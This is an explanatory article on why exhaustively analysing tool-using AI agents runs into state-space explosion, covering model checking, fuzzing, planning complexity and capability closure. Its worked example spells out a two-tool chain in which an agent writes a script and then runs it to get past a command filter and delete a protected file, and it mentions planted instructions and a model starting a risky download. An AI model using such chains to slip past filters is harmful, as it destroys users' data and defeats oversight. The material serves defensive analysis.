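# State-space explosion and the limits of exhaustively analysing AI agents with many tools

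## What would it mean to analyse a tool-using agent exhaustively?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools. A tool is a function with a name, a description, typed arguments and possible side effects. For example, a tool might read a file, send an email or run a command on a computer. People who give an agent access to real files and accounts want to know what it could do with them. The most thorough way to find out would be to examine every situation that any combination of its tools could bring about. Computer scientists can do this for small systems, but larger ones lead to *state-space explosion*, in which the number of possible situations grows exponentially as a system gains components, and each tool adds a component to an agent.

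### The agent loop and the tool registry

The agent works in a loop. The surrounding program sends the language model the user's request and definitions of the available tools. The model picks a tool and writes the arguments, then the program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. This repeats until the model returns a final answer instead of a tool call. Several rounds are normal. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with 60 network-management tools that needed about ten rounds for one task.

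In ordinary software, a developer decides in advance which library functions run and in what order, but in a tool-using agent the model decides this while the program runs. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications and found that 37.2% require a person to approve a tool call before it runs. In most of the others, any enabled tool runs as soon as the model calls it.

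Those applications all use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that wraps an outside service, such as a database or a browser, and offers one or more tools to agents. The application that contains the agent gets each server's tool definitions with a `tools/list` request and runs a tool with a `tools/call` request. It merges the tools from all its servers into a single registry, according to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*. An agent's *tool registry* is the set of tools that it can call or discover.

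Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a tool definition has a name and a schema for the arguments, usually a plain-language description, and sometimes an output schema and a few hints, for instance that the tool is read-only. No field sets out exactly what the tool changes, and the hints are often missing. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 locally run servers at random, got 195 of them to start, and found no hints on 58.8% of their tools. Clients must also treat any hints as untrusted unless they trust the server. So anyone who wants to know what a call does has to read the tool's code or try it out.

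### A small agent with two tools

*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that, with a little tightening, is small enough to analyse completely. A server offers two tools. `write_file` writes text to a file. `execute_command` runs a shell command after a filter checks its text for forbidden strings such as `rm`, the command that deletes files.

In a tighter version of the example, the agent's directory starts with one file, `ledger.txt`, which its owner wants to keep. `write_file` can create files but not overwrite them. The filter blocks every command whose own text would change a file, which makes it better than any real filter. The agent has only three possible calls. It can write `clean.sh`, a script that contains the line `rm ledger.txt`; try to run `rm ledger.txt` directly; or run `sh clean.sh`, which executes the script.

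The *state* of an agent is everything at one moment that can affect what happens next. For this agent, that means which files exist. A *transition* is a step from one state to the next. Each tool call makes one, even if it leaves the state unchanged. A *reachable state* is either the starting state or one that some sequence of allowed calls can produce from it. A *safety property* is a requirement that something bad never happens. If R is the set of reachable states and B the set of bad ones, the property holds exactly when R ∩ B is empty. For this agent, B contains every state without `ledger.txt`.

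| State | Files present | Write `clean.sh` | Run `rm ledger.txt` | Run `sh clean.sh` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | `ledger.txt` | leads to B | filter blocks it, stays in A | no such script, stays in A |
| B | `ledger.txt`, `clean.sh` | file exists, stays in B | filter blocks it, stays in B | leads to C |
| C (bad) | `clean.sh` | file exists, stays in C | filter blocks it, stays in C | nothing left to delete, stays in C |

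Two files, each present or absent, give four conceivable states. The fourth, an empty directory, is unreachable because no call deletes the script. State C can be reached in two calls, so the property fails.

Each tool passes when analysed alone, though. An agent that has only `write_file` can never lose the ledger, however many calls it makes, because the tool never touches an existing file. An agent that has only `execute_command` can never lose it either, because the filter blocks every command that would change a file directly and the directory contains no script to run. The two tools fail together because the filter inspects the command `sh clean.sh` but not the script that `write_file` created. A developer could fix this filter by making it read any script before running it, but to think of that, they would have to know that another tool can leave scripts in the directory. The same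 applies to every other kind of file that can change what a command does.

A *tool chain* is a sequence of calls in which a later call uses something an earlier call produced or changed. Zha and colleagues found this one in a real server, where it got past the command filter, and reproduced it in a sandbox, an isolated test machine. They explain that conventional program analysis misses it because neither function calls the other. A call graph (a map of which functions call which) therefore has no edge between them, even if the analyst has the complete source code of both. They are connected only when a model or a user invokes one after the other.

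The table can leave out the model's context, although the definition of state includes it, because the analysis allows any of the three calls at any time, whatever the context contains. This pessimistic assumption is reasonable because a large neural network chooses the calls and, as Stein noted in *How are AI agents used?* (2026), an agent that reads the open web is more likely to encounter planted instructions meant to manipulate it. However, the assumption means that the analysis may report a violation that the model would never commit in practice. Adding an approval step may not protect the ledger, since `sh clean.sh` also looks harmless to a person who doesn't open the script.

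With real agents, the context is harder to drop and the state is held in more places. Since July 2026 MCP has been stateless, meaning that a server cannot rely on the connection to link one call to the next, but the state still exists elsewhere. The release post of Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that a tool return an explicit handle, which the model passes back as an argument later. For a shopping basket, the server keeps the contents while the model's context holds the basket's identifier, and both are part of the state. Copies of the same thing can also become inconsistent. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, from 2025, describes an agent that can reach a code repository through both a browser and a terminal. Switching to another branch in the browser leaves the terminal on the old one, so an analyst who used a single variable for "the current branch" would model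 the agent incorrectly.

### What model checking and fuzzing promise

*Model checking* is an algorithmic check of whether every behaviour of a formal model satisfies a stated property. The analyst writes down the starting state, the effect of each call and the property. In its simplest form, the algorithm tries every call in the starting state, then every call in each new state it reaches, until no new states appear. For the agent above, the full search takes nine steps, three calls in each of three states. Those nine steps cover the infinitely many possible call sequences, because every sequence moves among the same three states. If the search reaches a state that violates the property, the analyst gets the list of calls that led there. If it finishes without reaching one, no violation exists in the model, but the real agent may behave differently. If the analyst had described `execute_command`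 as a tool that never changes a file, as the filter suggests, the check would have succeeded even though the real agent could still do damage through that tool.

*Fuzzing* means running a system on many generated inputs and watching for failures. For an agent, the inputs can be call sequences. The fuzzer generates a sequence, runs it on the real tools in a sandbox, checks whether the ledger still exists, then resets everything and tries the next. Nobody has to write a formal model of the tools, and a deleted ledger is a failure of the actual software. But a run without failures covers only the sequences it contained. With three calls to choose from, a random two-call sequence has a one in nine chance of deleting the ledger, and twenty such sequences in a row would all miss it about 9% of the time, since (8/9)²⁰ ≈ 0.095. If the fuzzer also has to generate the arguments, the odds are far worse,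 because it must produce a working script and then run it under the right file name. A fuzzer that chooses its inputs much more cleverly may still be unable to rule out a failure in a sequence it never ran.

### How many tools real agents have

Most real MCP servers have few tools. Zha and colleagues collected 10,121 servers between April and July 2025 and found 90,200 tools on them, an average of about nine per server; most servers expose fewer than 10. The 195 servers that Afsar got running had a median of 8 tools. Most of the 1,470 servers in the Microsoft survey had four or fewer. Afsar's sample has only servers from one package system, while Microsoft's combines a large directory with hand-picked popular entries, so the gap between four and eight may mean little.

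Some servers have far more tools, however. About one in twenty of the servers Afsar studied had 46 tools or more, and the largest had 300. The largest Microsoft found had 256, and each of the next ten had over 100. Some large servers are also popular, such as GitHub's, which had 91 tools when Microsoft looked. Large companies that convert their existing web interfaces into tools end up with even more. At Alibaba Cloud, according to Li and colleagues, an agent that supports only the company's Security Center service needs over 921 tools. Their system turns each operation of an existing interface into one tool, and the company has between 10,000 and 100,000 such operations.

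Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, extracted 1,328,233 tools from the source code of 110,482 server projects. This measure of the total supply counts tools in published code, much of which does not run. In Afsar's random sample, fewer than half of the servers started when tried once without passwords or keys.

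An agent that connects to several servers has the union of their tools. GitHub's server has 91 tools and Playwright, a popular server for controlling a browser, has 29, so an agent connected to both has 120. Tools that share a name still count separately, and applications can tell them apart by putting a server identifier in front of the name. Microsoft found 32 servers with a tool named `search` and eight with one named `execute_command`. Model Context Protocol's *client best practices* warn that as agents connect to more servers, they accumulate hundreds or thousands of tools, too many to load into the context at once. They recommend fetching definitions only when the model needs them. Li and colleagues do something similar with a gateway that searches more than 3,000 tools and passes the model a short list. This saves context, but the registry stays as large as before, and any tool in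 it can turn up in a later search.

The union matters because a tool chain can cross from one server to another. If `write_file` is on one server and `execute_command` is on a second, and both can access the same directory, an agent can delete the ledger just as easily. The two developers may never have heard of each other, and even a careful review of either server alone covers only half of the chain.

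A count of tools also gives equal weight to tools that differ greatly in what they can do. Stein separates narrow tools, such as one that sends a cryptocurrency, from general-purpose ones that control a whole browser or run arbitrary code. Using downloads as a proxy for use, Stein found that tools that directly modify something outside the agent rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and that general-purpose tools drove the increase. `execute_command` counts as one tool in every total above, but it accepts any command that passes its filter, and each command can have a different effect on the state.

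## Why does the number of reachable states grow exponentially with the number of tools?

For a registry of 40 tools, an analyst can count ordered pairs of tools, call sequences or reachable states. People often confuse these counts, although they grow at very different rates. Only the number of reachable states determines how long a model checker's full search takes, because the search visits each state once.

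### Pairs, sequences and states

An ordered pair consists of one tool and a different tool that the agent calls later. The first can be any of n tools and the second any of the other n − 1, so there are n(n − 1) pairs, or 1,560 for 40 tools. The ledger agent has two pairs, and only `write_file` followed by `execute_command` is harmful. Quadratic growth like this is fairly mild, since doubling the number of tools roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Even the 921 tools of Alibaba Cloud's Security Center agent make only 847,320 pairs. But a list of pairs leaves out every tool chain that needs three or more tools.

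An agent with n tools has nᵏ possible sequences of k calls, since it can call the same tool more than once. With 40 tools and five calls, that is 40⁵ = 102,400,000 sequences, even if no tool takes any arguments. The number of sequences grows exponentially with their length, but not with the number of tools. Doubling the tools to 80 multiplies it by 2⁵ = 32, while doubling the length to ten calls squares it, to about 10¹⁶. The network-management agent, with 60 tools and about ten rounds, has about 6 × 10¹⁷ possible sequences if it makes one call per round. Trying a million of them every second would take about 19,000 years.

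Many sequences, however, end in the same state. The ledger agent has three possible calls, so it has 59,049 sequences of ten calls, and all of them end in one of its three states. To work out how the number of states depends on the number of tools, the analyst has to know what the tools change.

### Independent changes give 2ⁿ states

Suppose that each of n tools takes no arguments and makes one lasting yes/no change, such as publishing a page, closing an account or switching off a backup. The agent can call any tool at any time, and no tool affects another's setting. The state is then a row of n digits, all 0 at the start, where digit i becomes 1 when the agent calls tool i.

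The agent can reach any row of 0s and 1s by calling exactly the tools whose digit is 1, in any order. Each of the n digits has two possible values, so there are 2ⁿ reachable states. Three tools give eight states: 000, 100, 010, 001, 110, 101, 011 and 111. A fourth tool doubles this to sixteen, because each of the eight can be followed by a 0 or a 1.

| Tools | Ordered pairs | Sequences of five calls | States, if each tool makes an independent yes/no change |
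|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 100,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 380 | 3,200,000 | 1,048,576 |
| 40 | 1,560 | 102,400,000 | about 1.1 trillion |
| 50 | 2,450 | 312,500,000 | about 1.1 quadrillion |
| 120 | 14,280 | about 25 billion | about 1.3 × 10³⁶ |

At a million states a second, a full search takes about 13 days for 40 tools and about 36 years for 50. States begin to outnumber five-call sequences at 23 tools. With 40 tools, a search that stops after five calls can reach only 760,099 of the 1.1 trillion states, those with at most five 1s, although every state can be reached within 40 calls.

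The last row has as many tools as an agent connected to both GitHub's server and Playwright's, but that agent would have a different number of reachable states. The n in 2ⁿ includes only tools that leave a lasting change. A tool that only reads a file adds no states, as long as the analyst leaves the agent's context out of the state. Tools that change the same setting also don't each double the number of states.

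In *A Parametric Analysis of the State Explosion Problem in Model Checking*, Demri, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen write that state explosion arises in systems described implicitly, as a combination of smaller subsystems. A tool registry is this kind of description. Its length grows in proportion to the number of tools, but the number of states it describes can double with each added tool.

### Dependence between tools can shrink the count

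Now suppose that the same n tools can run only in one fixed order, because each tool after the first needs an identifier that the previous tool creates. The state is then the number of tools that have run, from 0 to n, so there are n + 1 states, or 41 for forty tools instead of 1.1 trillion.

The ledger agent's three states are the case n = 2, because the agent can delete the ledger only after writing the script.

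Most registries probably lie between these extremes, with some tools that depend on each other and others that don't. If there are g independent groups, each with k tools that must run in a fixed order, every group has k + 1 possible positions and the whole system has (k + 1)ᵍ states. Valmari's *Stubborn Sets for Reduced State Space Generation* gives the same formula for processes that run side by side without interacting.

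| Arrangement of 40 tools | Reachable states | Search at a million states a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 independent tools | 1,099,511,627,776 | 13 days |
| 20 groups of 2 | 3,486,784,401 | 58 minutes |
| 8 groups of 5 | 1,679,616 | 1.7 seconds |
| 2 groups of 20 | 441 | under a millisecond |
| 1 group of 40 | 41 | under a millisecond |

Dependence between tools doesn't always reduce the number of reachable states this much. Suppose each tool can switch its own setting on and off. Tool 1 always works, but every later tool works only when the previous tool's setting is on and all settings before that are off. These tools depend on each other heavily, yet the agent can still reach all 2ⁿ states. With three tools, it passes through 000, 100, 110, 010, 011, 111, 101 and 001. With 40, it needs about a trillion calls to reach the last state.

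### When "interconnected" tools are the problem

The state space can explode even when an agent's tools are not interconnected, although interconnection is a common explanation. The 40 independent tools have no connections, yet they produce the largest number in the table. They are also the easiest to analyse. If every safety requirement concerns a single setting, the analyst can run 40 separate searches of two states each, 80 states in total. Requirements that concern several settings are hardly more difficult to check, since every combination of settings is reachable.

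*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example of such a requirement. An agent diagnosing a failed software deployment may select an unreviewed version of the program, record a review and send customers' traffic to the selected version. Each operation is permitted individually, but customers must not reach an unreviewed version. There are three yes/no facts, namely whether the version is selected, whether its review is recorded and whether traffic is sent to the selected version. They give eight states, one of them bad. No single tool reaches the bad state, but selecting the version and then sending the traffic does. An analyst who checks the tools one by one can miss this, but one who knows that the settings are independent can see it without a search.

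This shortcut doesn't work when tools share state. The ledger agent has fewer reachable states than it would if its two tools were independent, but checking each tool separately misses the state that matters.

The usual claim about interconnected tools holds under two conditions. First, the number of settings the agent can combine freely must grow in proportion to the number of tools, which makes the number of states exponential. Second, calls must depend on what other tools have changed, in ways that prevent the analyst from splitting the registry into small groups and checking each separately. With 40 independent tools, only the first condition holds, so checking 80 states is enough. If the 40 tools instead run in a fixed order, only the second holds, and there are 41 states to visit.

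When both conditions hold, any search that visits every state takes exponential time. Methods that don't visit every state sometimes take less. Clarke, in *Model Checking and the Curse of Dimensionality*, writes that the explosion is unavoidable in the worst case, but adds that clever data structures and search algorithms have let people verify systems with astronomical numbers of states.

### Arguments and hidden settings

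So far each tool has made one yes/no change, but most real tools take arguments. If a tool can leave its setting at any of m values, that setting multiplies the number of states by m instead of 2. Tripakis (2019), in *Formal System Modeling*, compares the effect of adding states to each component with the effect of adding components. Ten components with ten states each have 10¹⁰ combinations. Doubling the states of each component to 20 gives about 10¹³, while doubling the number of components to 20 gives 10²⁰. Tripakis concludes that the number of components matters more.

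For agents, this exponential growth occurs only with tools that have short lists of options. A `write_file` tool that accepts any text of 100 characters, with 95 printable characters to choose from, can produce about 10¹⁹⁸ different file contents, which is as many states as 657 yes/no tools contribute. If a tool creates a new calendar entry with each call and the number of entries has no upper limit, the set of reachable states is infinite, and a search that visits them one at a time never finishes unless the analyst sets a limit.

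Outside services add state that isn't in any tool definition. If an email service accepts only 100 messages a day, the same call works at first and later fails, so the analyst needs a counter with 101 values, which can multiply the number of states by 101. State also multiplies when an agent can reach the same code repository through both a browser and a terminal. If the repository has ten branches, each view can be on any of them, which gives 100 combinations instead of ten. Some of this state can also change without any call from the agent, for instance when a colleague edits a file, so the model needs transitions for other people's actions.

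### The agent's history as part of the state

The table for the ledger agent left out the model's context. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, counts an agent's memory and its history of tool calls as part of the state. If the state contains a complete record of past calls, every sequence of calls leads to a different state, so the search can't merge any states. The ledger agent has three states if we count only the files. With its full history, it has 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3¹⁰ = 88,573 after at most ten calls, and the number roughly triples with each further call. For 40 tools without arguments, the total after at most five calls is 105,025,641.

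The same idea applies to the text a language model reads and writes. The model processes text as *tokens*, short pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and its context window limits how many it can take into account. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues proved in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) that a model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens is equivalent to a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Its states are the roughly Tᴷ token sequences that fit in the window. A toy model with two tokens and a window of three has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, few enough for Zekri and colleagues to write out the probability of every transition. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, they put the number of possible transitions at about 10⁹⁶³².

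In their chain, every token has a probability above zero at every step, so every full window is reachable, including windows that contain any tool call short enough to fit. This supports the pessimistic assumption that the agent might make any call at any time. In practice, many systems block the least likely tokens, which makes some of these windows unreachable.

An analyst who adopts that assumption can usually leave out most of the history. If the agent must not send email after it has read the salary file, one extra digit is enough to record whether it has read the file. This at most doubles the number of states. The review in Zhu and Wang's example is another such digit.

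### Subtasks that run in parallel

An agent can also split a task into subtasks that run at the same time, sometimes by handing them to other agents. The calls within a subtask keep their order, but calls from different subtasks can mix in many orders, called *interleavings*. If subtasks A and B each make two calls, the possible orders are AABB, ABAB, ABBA, BAAB, BABA and BBAA.

In general, if the subtasks have l₁, l₂, …, lₘ calls, the number of interleavings is

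(l₁ + l₂ + … + lₘ)! / (l₁! × l₂! × … × lₘ!)

The numerator counts every way to arrange all the calls. Each subtask allows only one of the lᵢ! orders of its own calls, so the formula divides by lᵢ! for each subtask. In the example, this gives 4!/(2! × 2!) = 24/4 = 6. Three subtasks with two calls each have 90 interleavings. Zhu and Wang use this formula as an upper bound because some orders are impossible when one subtask must wait for another.

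The order of the calls can change the result. Suppose an account holds 100 dollars, A adds 10 and B adds 20. Each subtask reads the balance with its first call and writes the new balance with its second. In AABB and BBAA, the account ends with 130 dollars. In the other four orders, both subtasks read 100 before either writes, so the last write erases the other deposit and leaves 110 or 120. An analyst who tried only AABB would miss this error.

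As with sequences, there can be far more interleavings than states. If the state records only how many calls each subtask has completed, eight subtasks with five calls each have about 1.9 × 10³¹ interleavings but only 6⁸ = 1,679,616 states. When each subtask has a single call, the formula reduces to n!, which *Unfoldings* (Esparza and Heljanko) gives as the number of possible orders of n independent actions. Forty such actions have about 8 × 10⁴⁷ orders but only 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, states.

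A checker that goes through the possible orders of subtasks one at a time quickly reaches its limit as subtasks are added. Zhu and Wang built one that decides whether an agent may carry out a combination of subtasks, and it rejects any combination with more than 4,096 possible orders. It accepted six subtasks with no required order, which can be arranged in 6! = 720 ways, but rejected an input with 5,040 orders, the number for seven unordered subtasks.

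### One plan or all possible plans

Dantas and colleagues write that the number of states "grows exponentially with plan length". They give the *branching factor*, the number of options at each step, as the size of the model's vocabulary, about 100,000 tokens. Whether the growth is exponential depends on whether the analyst is checking one plan or every plan the agent might produce.

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that checks one plan at a time. A language model translates a written plan into a formal model with a variable called `stage` that keeps the actions in the listed order. If the starting state is known and every action has one predictable result, a plan with k actions produces a line of k + 1 states. A model with 20 yes/no facts and 11 stages has about 11.5 million conceivable states, but a ten-action plan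 visits only 11 of them. VeriPlan, another plan checker, also uses linear sequences of steps without branches or conditions, according to *Soteria* (2026). For plans like these, the number of reachable states grows linearly with the plan's length.

Uncertain results can make the number of reachable states grow exponentially with the length of a plan. If each action can turn out in two ways and every result leaves a lasting trace, a plan with ten actions can lead to 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 states, including the starting state. If each action can either succeed or fail, and a failure ends the plan, there are only 21.

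Across all possible plans, the number of call sequences grows exponentially with length, and so does the number of states if each state includes the full history. Without the history, the number of states can stop growing. The ledger agent never has more than three states, and the number of states for the 40 independent tools reaches its maximum after 40 calls.

Dantas and colleagues report that this kind of model checking is limited to 5 to 30 actions, citing Ramani and colleagues. A fixed plan with 30 predictable actions has only 31 states, so state explosion can't be what stops a check of such a plan. The difficulties that Ramani and colleagues describe come from translation, such as when a language model writes a formal model that is invalid or doesn't match the plan.

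### What counts as one step

The claim about vocabulary is wrong because a token is not a tool call. Dantas and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of actions from the agent's tool set, so its branching factor is the number of different calls available. That number is three for the ledger agent, 40 for a registry of 40 tools without arguments, and about 10¹⁹⁸ for a `write_file` that accepts any 100-character text. A vocabulary size of 100,000 is far too high in the first two cases and far too low in the third.

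An analyst can instead count each token as a step, which makes the vocabulary size the branching factor. Ten calls of 30 tokens each then become 300 steps. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each call has 100,000³⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰ possible token strings. Nearly all of these are invalid calls, and most of the valid ones differ in ways that don't matter to the requirement, such as an extra blank line in a script.

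The size of the state space therefore depends partly on how much detail the analyst keeps. The table for the ledger agent records only which files exist, which is enough because the agent can write just one script. If `write_file` accepted any text, "`clean.sh` exists" would cover both scripts that delete the ledger and scripts that print the date. Adding one digit for whether the script deletes the ledger would separate them and raise the number of conceivable states from four to eight, rather than to 10¹⁹⁸. But someone would have to work out the value of that digit for every text the agent might write.

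## When can reachability be computed without visiting every state?

A large state space doesn't by itself make a question hard, as the example of the 40 independent tools shows. The difficulty depends on how the tools affect one another, and researchers in automated planning worked out much of this relationship decades before language models could call tools. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Checking whether an agent can reach a bad state is the same problem, with the bad state as the goal.

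### When actions can both add and delete facts

Many planners describe actions in a format called STRIPS, which dates from 1971. A state is a list of facts, each true or false. An action has *preconditions*, the facts that must be true or false for it to work, and *effects*, the facts it adds (makes true) or deletes (makes false). For the ledger agent, running `sh clean.sh` has the precondition that `clean.sh` exists, and its effect is to delete the fact that `ledger.txt` exists.

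Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether such actions can reach a goal is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of yes/no problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes, and a PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Most computer scientists believe that these problems need more than polynomial time and are harder than NP-complete problems, but nobody has proved either claim.

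The computer needs little memory because it can search by midpoints. To find out whether one state leads to another within N steps, it tries every possible state as the midpoint and checks each half in the same way, with N/2 steps. With 40 facts, the shortest plan has fewer than 2⁴⁰ steps, since a longer one would visit some state twice and could skip the loop. Halving 2⁴⁰ forty times gives 1, so the computer needs to remember only about 40 midpoints at once, each 40 bits long. The method saves memory but not time, because it may check the same states over and over.

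Bylander showed that the problem is this hard by translating a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into STRIPS actions. The facts record which symbol is in each position on the machine's tape and what the machine is about to do. Each step of the machine becomes three actions with at most two preconditions and two effects apiece. A registry of very simple tools can therefore behave like a computer with limited memory, and working out what it can reach may amount to predicting what an arbitrary program will do.

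Bylander showed that the problem stays PSPACE-complete even if each action has only one effect, as long as it can have any number of preconditions. He conjectured that a fixed limit on preconditions would make the problem easier. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work disproved this for a limit of two. With one precondition and one effect, the problem is at least NP-hard, but its exact complexity is still unknown. Using a solver, Edelkamp and colleagues found that the shortest plan in this case needs at most 29 actions with five facts and 39 with six. With more preconditions, shortest plans can be exponentially long, as with the 40 on/off settings that take about a trillion calls to reach their last state.

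PSPACE-completeness describes the worst case. It makes a fast algorithm for every registry very unlikely, but many individual registries may still be easy to analyse. Bylander mentions related work showing that an algorithm can efficiently solve most planning problems drawn from certain random distributions. A calendar server is also unlikely to simulate a Turing machine by accident, but an agent that can write and run its own programs has a general-purpose computer among its tools.

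### When tools only add facts

Reachability is easy to compute if no call deletes anything and no tool requires a fact to be false. For example, an office agent might start with a supplier's name and have six tools.

| Tool | Needs | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| `find_invoice` | supplier name | invoice number |
| `read_invoice` | invoice number | bank details |
| `request_approval` | invoice number | approval code |
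| `pay_invoice` | bank details and approval code | payment sent |
| `export_payroll` | admin password | payroll file |
| `share_file` | payroll file | payroll public |

At first, only `find_invoice` can run, and it adds the invoice number. That allows `read_invoice` to add the bank details and `request_approval` to add the approval code. `pay_invoice` needs both, so it can run only now, and it adds "payment sent". The two remaining tools still lack their inputs, so the algorithm stops at a *fixed point*, where another pass over the tools would add nothing.

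The five facts the algorithm has found, including the supplier name, are the *closure* of the starting fact. The agent can send a payment but can't publish the payroll, because nothing gives it the admin password. The algorithm never had to choose between `read_invoice` and `request_approval`, or try them in both orders, because no call takes away what another needs. All the reachable facts can also be true at once, so a requirement that two facts never occur together fails exactly when both are in the closure.

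A program can do this with a counter for each tool that records how many of its inputs are missing. The counter for `pay_invoice` starts at 2, falls to 1 when the bank details arrive and reaches 0 when the approval code arrives. For n facts and m tools with at most k inputs each, the work is proportional to n + mk. With 2,000 facts and 921 tools that need up to five inputs each, n + mk is 2,000 + 921 × 5 = 6,605, which takes a laptop well under a second. For 40 independent tools, the algorithm adds 40 facts without checking the 1.1 trillion combinations.

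The result is only as accurate as the table. If `read_invoice` also returned the admin password but the table didn't list it, the algorithm would miss the route to the payroll. MCP tool definitions have no field for this information, so someone has to supply it.

*ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) models a test registry of 100 synthetic tools. Each tool has a list of the items it needs and the items it produces, and the state only ever gains items. Babu and Iyer wanted the shortest route to a goal, so that the agent would see only the next tool it needs. Finding the shortest route is harder than deciding whether the goal can be reached. Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan of a given length exists is NP-complete even if every action needs one fact and adds one fact. The hard part is choosing a small set of intermediate facts that serves many goals at once.

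Babu and Iyer's algorithm searches through sets of accumulated items. With 100 tools, there can be at most 166,751 such sets within three calls and about 19 trillion within ten. The example tasks they list need two or three calls. An analyst who only wants to know whether a bad outcome is possible doesn't need the shortest route, so they can use the closure instead.

### Capability hypergraphs

Spera developed a formal version of this add-only model for AI agents in early 2026. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) defines a *capability hypergraph* as a finite set V of capabilities and a set of rules called hyperedges. Under a hyperedge (S, T), an agent with every capability in S also gets every capability in T. Unlike an edge in an ordinary graph, which joins one point to one other, a hyperedge can start from several points, so it can represent `pay_invoice` directly.

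The closure cl(A) of a starting set A is the smallest set that contains A and obeys every rule. If F is the set of forbidden capabilities, A is safe exactly when cl(A) ∩ F is empty. This resembles testing whether R ∩ B is empty for whole states, but V may have a few hundred members when R has trillions.

Spera's main safety theorem is that two agents can each be safe alone and unsafe together. Suppose "payment sent" is forbidden. An agent that starts with only the bank details can't reach it, and neither can one that starts with only the approval code. If they share what they have, they can run `pay_invoice`, which needs both. The proof is essentially this example, and it depends on a rule with at least two inputs. If every rule had a single input, the two agents together could reach only what at least one of them could reach alone.

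Checking every pair of components isn't enough either, since a rule may need three inputs. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) reports cases in agent harnesses, the software around a model, where every component and every pair was safe but three together were not. A registry of 921 tools has about 130 million groups of three. The closure algorithm doesn't need to check each group, but it does need the rule that connects the three inputs, and an analyst may discover that rule by testing groups.

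The theorem proves that such failures are possible, but not that they are common. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how common they are among agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an agent. They labelled each of 1,520 skills with up to eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and listed ten forbidden combinations of capabilities. On their own, 651 of the skills contained no forbidden combination, but 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills did.

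Most of these warnings were false alarms. Wang and colleagues had a person review 200 of the matches and estimated that 18.2% of all matches were real risks. One reason is that their labels came from searching code and descriptions for fixed text patterns, which sometimes produces wrong labels. Whether an agent acts on a real risk also depends on its model. In a test of skill pairs that together could download and run a program, Claude Haiku 4.5 started the download in all 39 trials with a direct request, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused.

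Spera also classifies how hard several questions about capability hypergraphs are. Finding a plan takes polynomial time, because the closure algorithm can record the order in which it applied the rules. An *emergent* capability, such as "payment sent", is one that the agent can reach only by using a rule with two or more inputs. Deciding whether an agent has any emergent capabilities is P-complete. Such problems can be solved in polynomial time, but computer scientists doubt that splitting the work among many processors can make solving them dramatically faster.

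A third result concerns *minimal unsafe sets*, which are unsafe but become safe if any one member is removed. The bank details and the approval code form such a set. Spera states that deciding whether a given set B is minimal and unsafe is coNP-complete, which would make it about as hard as an NP-complete problem. This claim can't be right unless P = NP, because a simple test takes polynomial time. The analyst first checks that the closure of B contains something forbidden, then removes each member of B in turn and checks that the closure of the remaining set contains nothing forbidden. For a set of five capabilities, this takes six closures. Smaller subsets need no check, because every subset of a safe set is safe.

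Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can take exponential time. For example, if a harmful outcome needs one tool from each of 20 pairs, the 40 tools have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 minimal unsafe sets. *Computational Aspects of Monotone Dualization* (Eiter, Makino and Gottlob, 2006) uses the same construction to show that such a list can be exponentially longer than the description it comes from.

Spera proposes computing the list in advance so that a system can quickly check any group of agents that might work together. But the system can also check a group without the list by combining the agents' capabilities and computing one closure, which takes linear time.

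### Updating the answer when the registry changes

Spera proves that capability hypergraphs are equivalent to the propositional form of Datalog, a rule language for databases. Each tool becomes a rule. For `pay_invoice`, it is

has(bank details) ∧ has(approval code) ⇒ has(payment sent)

where ∧ means "and". The translation works in both directions and preserves the closure, so an analyst can use existing Datalog methods. As Spera acknowledges, the resemblance between such rules and hyperedges was already well known.

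One useful method is to record where each fact came from. Suppose a developer adds `read_settings`, which needs no input and returns a configuration file that contains the admin password. The program can start from the old closure and add the password, the payroll file and "payroll public" without rechecking the invoice tools. The record for "payroll public" then lists the tools in the chain, `read_settings`, `export_payroll` and `share_file`, so the developer can remove one of them.

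Removing a tool takes more care, because another tool may provide the same thing. If the registry also has `look_up_supplier`, which gets the bank details directly from the supplier's name, the agent can still pay after the developer removes `read_invoice`. A Datalog method called *delete and rederive* first removes everything that might have depended on the missing tool, here the bank details and "payment sent". It then looks for other ways to get them. `look_up_supplier` restores the bank details, and `pay_invoice` restores "payment sent". Without this second step, the program would wrongly report that the agent is safe.

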